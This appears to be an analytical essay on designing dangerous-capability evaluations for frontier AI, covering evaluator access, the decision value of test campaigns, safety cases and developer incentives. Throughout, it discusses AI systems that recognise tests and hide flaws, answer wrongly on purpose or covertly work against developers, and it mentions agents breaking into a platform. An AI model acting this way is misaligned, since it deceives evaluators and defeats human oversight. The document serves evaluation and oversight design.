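Outside evaluators are usually limited by time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that the external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had only a week with each model. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In three weeks or less, evaluators can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to build new tests or rerun failed ones. Longer access ties up the developer's staff and may delay the release. The developer may also change the model in the meantime, so the evaluators test a different version from the one it releases.

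Trials with human participants measure how much more people can do with a model than with search engines and other existing tools. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) finds that existing studies of how much models help people with harmful tasks, including those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, have too few participants, lack control groups or use inconsistent methods. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a model raises people's success rate from 10% to 20%, researchers need about 200 people with the model and 200 without it.

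Inspecting a model's internals requires more access than developers usually give outsiders. Black-box access only lets evaluators send prompts and read the output, while white-box access also lets them examine and alter the model's internal activity and retrain it. Charnock and colleagues cite studies that used these white-box methods to find dangerous capabilities that prompting had missed. Deeper access makes the model easier to copy or steal, but evaluators can reduce this risk by working on site or through an interface that keeps the model on the developer's servers.

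| Kind of test | What it can settle | Main sources of error |
|---|---|---|
| Question sets | Whether a system lacks knowledge that a dangerous task requires | Deliberate wrong answers, leaked questions |
| Agent tasks | Whether a system can do a dangerous task, or fails often | Recognition of the test, missed failures, low computing budgets |
| Red-teaming | Whether attackers can get past the safeguards | Attackers with too little skill or time |
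| Trials with human participants | How much a system helps people of a given skill | Small samples, harmless substitute tasks |
| Inspection of internals | Whether there are signs of a hidden ability or motive | Misread signals |
| Monitored limited release | How often a system fails in real use | Untypical users, missed failures |

A system that recognises tests and hides a flaw may give a reassuring result in all of the first three kinds of test. Question sets are also limited because single prompts may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops. Anthropic made this argument in November, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

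Inspecting a system's internals doesn't depend on its answers, but Donnelly and colleagues found no internal method that reliably detected when a system had recognised a test without saying so. In a limited release there is no test to recognise, but the release exposes real people to harm, so it is unsuitable where a single failure could be catastrophic.

### Why the values of tests do not add up

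Suppose that in the release example q, the chance that an unsafe system recognises the whole campaign as a test and behaves well throughout, is 0.05. A plan of 600 trials costs 0.30 and is worth nothing, because even an unlimited number of trials without unsafe behaviour could not justify release. Realism work, which makes the tests more like real use, is also worth nothing by itself, because it produces no evidence about the system.

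If realism work cuts q to 0.01, a clean run of 600 trials lowers the probability that the system is unsafe to 0.31%, and the evaluator can release it. Together, the realism work and the trials are worth 0.55. The trials cost 0.30, so she should be willing to spend up to about 0.25 on realism.

That assumes the realism work succeeds. Suppose it has only an even chance of success. She could check the outcome before running the trials by running the tests on models she knows to be flawed. With that check, the realism work is worth half as much, about 0.13. Without it, q averages 0.03, and neither the trials nor the realism work is worth doing. The check is therefore also worth up to 0.13, even though it gives her no information about the system she has to judge.

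She could instead pay for a second campaign of 600 trials, built by another team. If an unsafe system has a 5% chance of recognising each campaign, independently of the other, the two campaigns are worth 0.75 together. If a system that recognises one has a 50% chance of recognising the other, they are worth 0.30, half their combined cost. If that chance is 80% or more, they are worth nothing.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, give a formula that explains the difference:

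confidence after both results ÷ confidence after the first = P(second result | claim is true, first result) ÷ P(second result | first result)

A second test result supports a claim most when, given the first result, it is likely if the claim is true and unlikely if it is false. In the example, the claim is that the system is safe, and release requires 99.01% confidence. A clean first campaign raises confidence to 98.71%. If the system can use the same cue to recognize both campaigns as tests, an unsafe system that passed the first will almost certainly pass the second, so a second clean result raises confidence only to 98.77%. If recognizing one campaign is independent of recognizing the other, a second clean result raises confidence to 99.93%, which is enough for release.

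A limited release can also make trials useful. Suppose that releasing an unsafe system to a few monitored users does 5% of the harm of a full release and always reveals whether the system is unsafe. If the probability that the system is unsafe starts at 0.2, the expected harm of a limited release is 1.0, which exceeds the 0.8 that perfect information is worth. A limited release becomes better than holding the system back once that probability falls below 1 in 6. The best plan is then to run about 294 trials and, if they are clean, start the limited release.

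| Plan, with q starting at 0.05 | Value for the decision | Cost, including expected harm during the test | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 trials | 0 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| Realism work, then 600 trials | 0.55 | 0.30 plus the realism work | 0.25 minus the realism work |
| Two campaigns of 600 trials, recognised independently | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Limited release alone | 0.80 | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| 294 trials, then limited release | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

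The last plan has the highest net value, although its trials are too few to justify a full release even if q is zero. They only have to justify a small-scale release. This result depends heavily on the assumptions that monitoring is perfect and that harm is capped. A developer can cap the harm from a faulty refund agent, but may not be able to cap the harm from a model that helps an early user build a weapon.

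### Information against burden

Regulators also have to decide how much testing to demand. Under European Union law, a measure must be proportionate, which means suitable, necessary and balanced. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to the tests that the EU's AI Act requires of developers of the most advanced models. The paper grew out of workshops held by the European Commission's AI Office.

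A test is suitable if it provides at least a minimum amount of information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues judge this by whether the test is realistic, can detect meaningful changes in performance, concerns the risk in question and follows sound measurement practice. A test is necessary if no less burdensome test is at least as informative. The burden includes the money, computing and staff time a test uses, and how far it intrudes on the developer's business. Balancing then means choosing among the necessary tests based on how dangerous the model seems and how much of a burden the developer can bear.

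One case study compares three tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval is the cheapest and points the model to code that contains planted flaws. If a model fails even with this help, it is unlikely to succeed in practice, but success with it is only a weak sign of danger. BountyBench is closer to the work of security experts and takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws and appears to be the most expensive. A regulator might require only HonestCyberEval at first, and the others if there are signs of higher risk.

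This procedure is sensible for a regulator who cannot state a prior or the losses, and it rules out tests that cost more and give less information. But Mougan and colleagues measure a test's information about a risk, not its effect on a decision. They say that no single metric can compare tests, and they leave the final balance to a "scientifically grounded normative judgment". An evaluator with a stated decision and losses can compare tests by a single metric, the value of each test.

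A regulator who judged tests one at a time would also reject both the 600 trials and the realism work, so she should compare whole testing campaigns. A cheap first test can clear a model only if the model was trying to succeed. Mougan and colleagues note that a given cost is harder on a small developer, but a developer's small size doesn't reduce the harm its model could do.

### A full campaign plan

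The following plan puts these points in order and compares whole branches from the start, because a planner who looks only one test ahead would reject useful combinations.

1. **Set the terms.** Write down the decision, the losses, the prior and the tolerated risk. Reject any test that could not change the decision, either alone or together with others.
2. **Run cheap tests that could settle the matter.** If the system clearly has a forbidden capability, hold it back. If it fails even simplified tasks despite good elicitation and no sign of sandbagging, treat the capability as absent. Otherwise, continue.
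3. **Test the tests.** Plant known failures to check the grader, and run part of the campaign on models known to be flawed. If the grader misses failures or the flawed models pass, fix the tests before paying for more trials.
4. **Run the main trials.** Have a person check every recorded failure. If a failure is real, stop and hold the system back. After a repair, use new tasks.
5. **Act on a clean run.** Release the system if the remaining risk is below the tolerated level. If it isn't, consider a limited release or a test with different sources of error, and hold the system back if neither is worth its cost.
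6. **Keep watching.** Compare failures in use with the forecasts, and retest when updates or cheaper computing could have changed the answer.

A test is worth running first as a screen if it uses less of the budget than it is expected to save in later testing. Suppose a screen catches 40% of unsafe systems in the release example. It has an 8% chance of ending the campaign and avoiding 600 trials, so it is worth up to 0.024. If the trials would stop at the first failure anyway, an unsafe system uses only about 100 of them, and the screen is worth only 0.004. Screening is more useful when the later tests are long and must run to the end, as in many trials with human participants.

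The plan needs a reserve of time and money because some results will fit none of the models in the evaluator's ensemble, and an evaluator who has already committed the whole budget cannot follow them up. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, outside researchers investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they first had two days on site and ended up with six, after OpenAI invited them back twice. They also had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. No formula gives the right size for a reserve.

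The evaluator should date and store the plan before the first result, including what counts as a failure, which trials count and what she will do after each result. Otherwise, she or the developer could later drop an unfavorable run or move the threshold. She may still change the plan when something unexpected happens, if she records the change and the reason and also reports the results under the original rules.

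### Combining evidence into one safety claim

At the end of a test campaign, someone has to combine several kinds of evidence into one judgement. Developers of aircraft and other dangerous systems often do this with a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) sets out one method, Assurance 2.0, for judging how far to trust such a case. Barrett and colleagues applied this method to a case that an AI model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

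In this method, the developer first builds a logical argument from the evidence up to the main claim. Critics inside and outside the company then look for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt any part of the argument, and the developer tries to answer them. Finally, the developer lists the doubts that remain and decides whether they are acceptable.

Assurance 2.0 also has two simple ways to calculate confidence in a claim that holds only if all its parts hold. The product method multiplies the probabilities of the parts, which requires the parts to be independent. The sum-of-doubts method subtracts the sum of the probabilities that each part is false from 1. This gives a valid lower limit however the parts are related, although Barrett and colleagues say that both methods assume independence.

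They tried both methods on the claim that a developer could detect a new type of attack and take its model offline within seven days. The argument had seven parts, such as detecting the attack within one day. They used illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80% for the three main steps, along with values for the supporting assumptions. The product method gave a confidence of 20%, and the sum of doubts gave zero. An overall confidence of 95% would require about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven parts, and the 99.01% needed in the release example would require 99.86% in each.

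Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers could reach such figures for uncertain future events. They also cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners, of whom 13 viewed numerical confidence negatively and only one viewed it positively. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves advise using the numbers mainly to compare arguments or to see where more work is needed.

Part of the difficulty comes from treating a safety case as if it fails whenever any part of it fails. Each added claim then lowers confidence, so a thorough case can score worse than a careless one. When several tests address the same claim, however, each good result raises confidence, and raises it more if the tests have different sources of error. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) presents a newer method that calculates confidence differently depending on how independent and diverse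 the parts are.

An evaluator can use both ideas by combining the tests of each claim with Bayes' rule, allowing for shared errors, and then budgeting the sum of the remaining doubts across claims. In the release example with q cut to 0.01, the clean run leaves a doubt of 0.31%. The tolerated total is 0.99%, so 0.68% remains for everything else, such as the chance that the developer releases a different version from the one she tested.

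Barrett and colleagues also suggest that developers first examine the doubts that are likely to prove justified, take little effort to settle and would do the most damage to the argument. This is similar to choosing tests by net value, although it assumes that the doubts are independent.

### What developers and regulators would choose

The calculations so far count all the harm from a wrong release. A developer pays the full cost of testing and delay but may bear only a small part of that harm. The table shows the fixed number of trials a developer would choose in the original release example, with q = 0, if it considered only its own losses.

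| Share of the harm the developer bears | Trials it would choose | Probability unsafe after a clean run | Expected harm from a wrong release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 597 | 0.06% | 0.05 |
| 5% | 299 | 1.2% | 0.99 |
| 1% | 138 | 5.9% | 5.0 |

If the developer held the system back untested, the expected loss would be 0.80. A developer that bears 5% of the harm therefore leaves society worse off by testing, because a clean run leads it to release too early.

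The developer would also choose different kinds of test than society would. With q at 0.05, realism work that cuts q to 0.01 is worth about 0.25 to society. It is worth only about 0.04 to a developer that bears 5% of the harm, because that developer would release the system after a clean run anyway. The developer therefore has little reason to fund work that removes hidden risks, and more reason to buy short tests that can justify an early release. Liability or reputation could increase its share of the loss. A regulator can have the opposite bias if the public blames it for disasters but not for delays, and may then demand tests that are not worth their cost.

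Outside evaluators help less if the developer decides what they can examine. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that four organisations would assess its work from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect such behaviour. Developers have the least incentive to investigate hidden risks like these. But according to Mother Jones, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, and chooses which staff Apollo can speak to.

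The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but says it falls short of the "employee-level access" that the company's chief executive promised. Some limits may have good security reasons, but evidence of a problem could still lie outside the permitted scope, so a reassuring report should carry less weight.

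Scheduling assessments independently of model releases could reduce the pressure to finish quickly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whole companies, using their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they monitor AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a release is due. The companies still had to approve which non-public information METR could publish.

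### Sequential tests designed for social benefit

*Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) models a similar conflict of interest in medicine. A company decides whether to keep testing a drug, and a regulator decides how much of the cost to refund.

The regulator first announces the refund, which it pays only if it approves the drug. The company then chooses how many patients to include in a trial, sees the result and updates its beliefs. It can then run another trial or give up. The regulator tracks the evidence with an e-process, a running measure that remains valid however often the regulator checks it. It approves the drug if the measure reaches a fixed level, which limits the chance of approving an inadequate drug to 5%.

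Backward induction gives the company's best testing plan, so the regulator can work out how the company would respond to each refund and pick the refund with the highest social benefit. A slightly larger refund usually costs the regulator more without changing how the company tests. The company changes its testing only at certain refund levels, so the regulator needs to compare only those levels.

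Artola Velasco and colleagues simulated an antibiotic that works in 65% of patients, above the required 50%. Approval would be worth $240 million to the company and $2 billion to society. Each trial costs $48.9 million plus $66,000 per patient. Four trials of 200 patients, the most the company may run, would cost $248 million, more than the drug would earn. The best refund, 10.8% of the trial costs, raised the social benefit by about 5.5% and made the company about 22% less likely to give up.

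Testing in stages made a larger difference. When each design had its best refund, the staged design produced a social benefit more than 35% higher than a single trial of up to 800 patients.

AI regulators can also predict how a developer will respond before they set the rules, and testing in stages has the same advantage for AI. The refund fits less well. Antibiotic companies may stop testing too early because most of the benefit goes to other people, whereas an AI developer may release too early because most of the harm falls on other people. A refund paid only on approval would give the developer another reason to seek a pass. A regulator who wants better AI tests should pay for work that makes tests more realistic, or for independent trials, whatever the results.

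The model's social benefit also leaves out the loss from approving a bad product. The model only sets a 5% limit on how often this happens. In the release example, that limit allows release after 299 clean trials, which is too early. The evidence measure that Artola Velasco and colleagues use for antibiotics would require more clean trials, about 470, to show a failure rate below 1%, but only because it is poorly suited to rare failures. To adapt the model to AI, a regulator would have to subtract the expected harm of wrongful releases from the social benefit and base the required evidence on the size of that harm.
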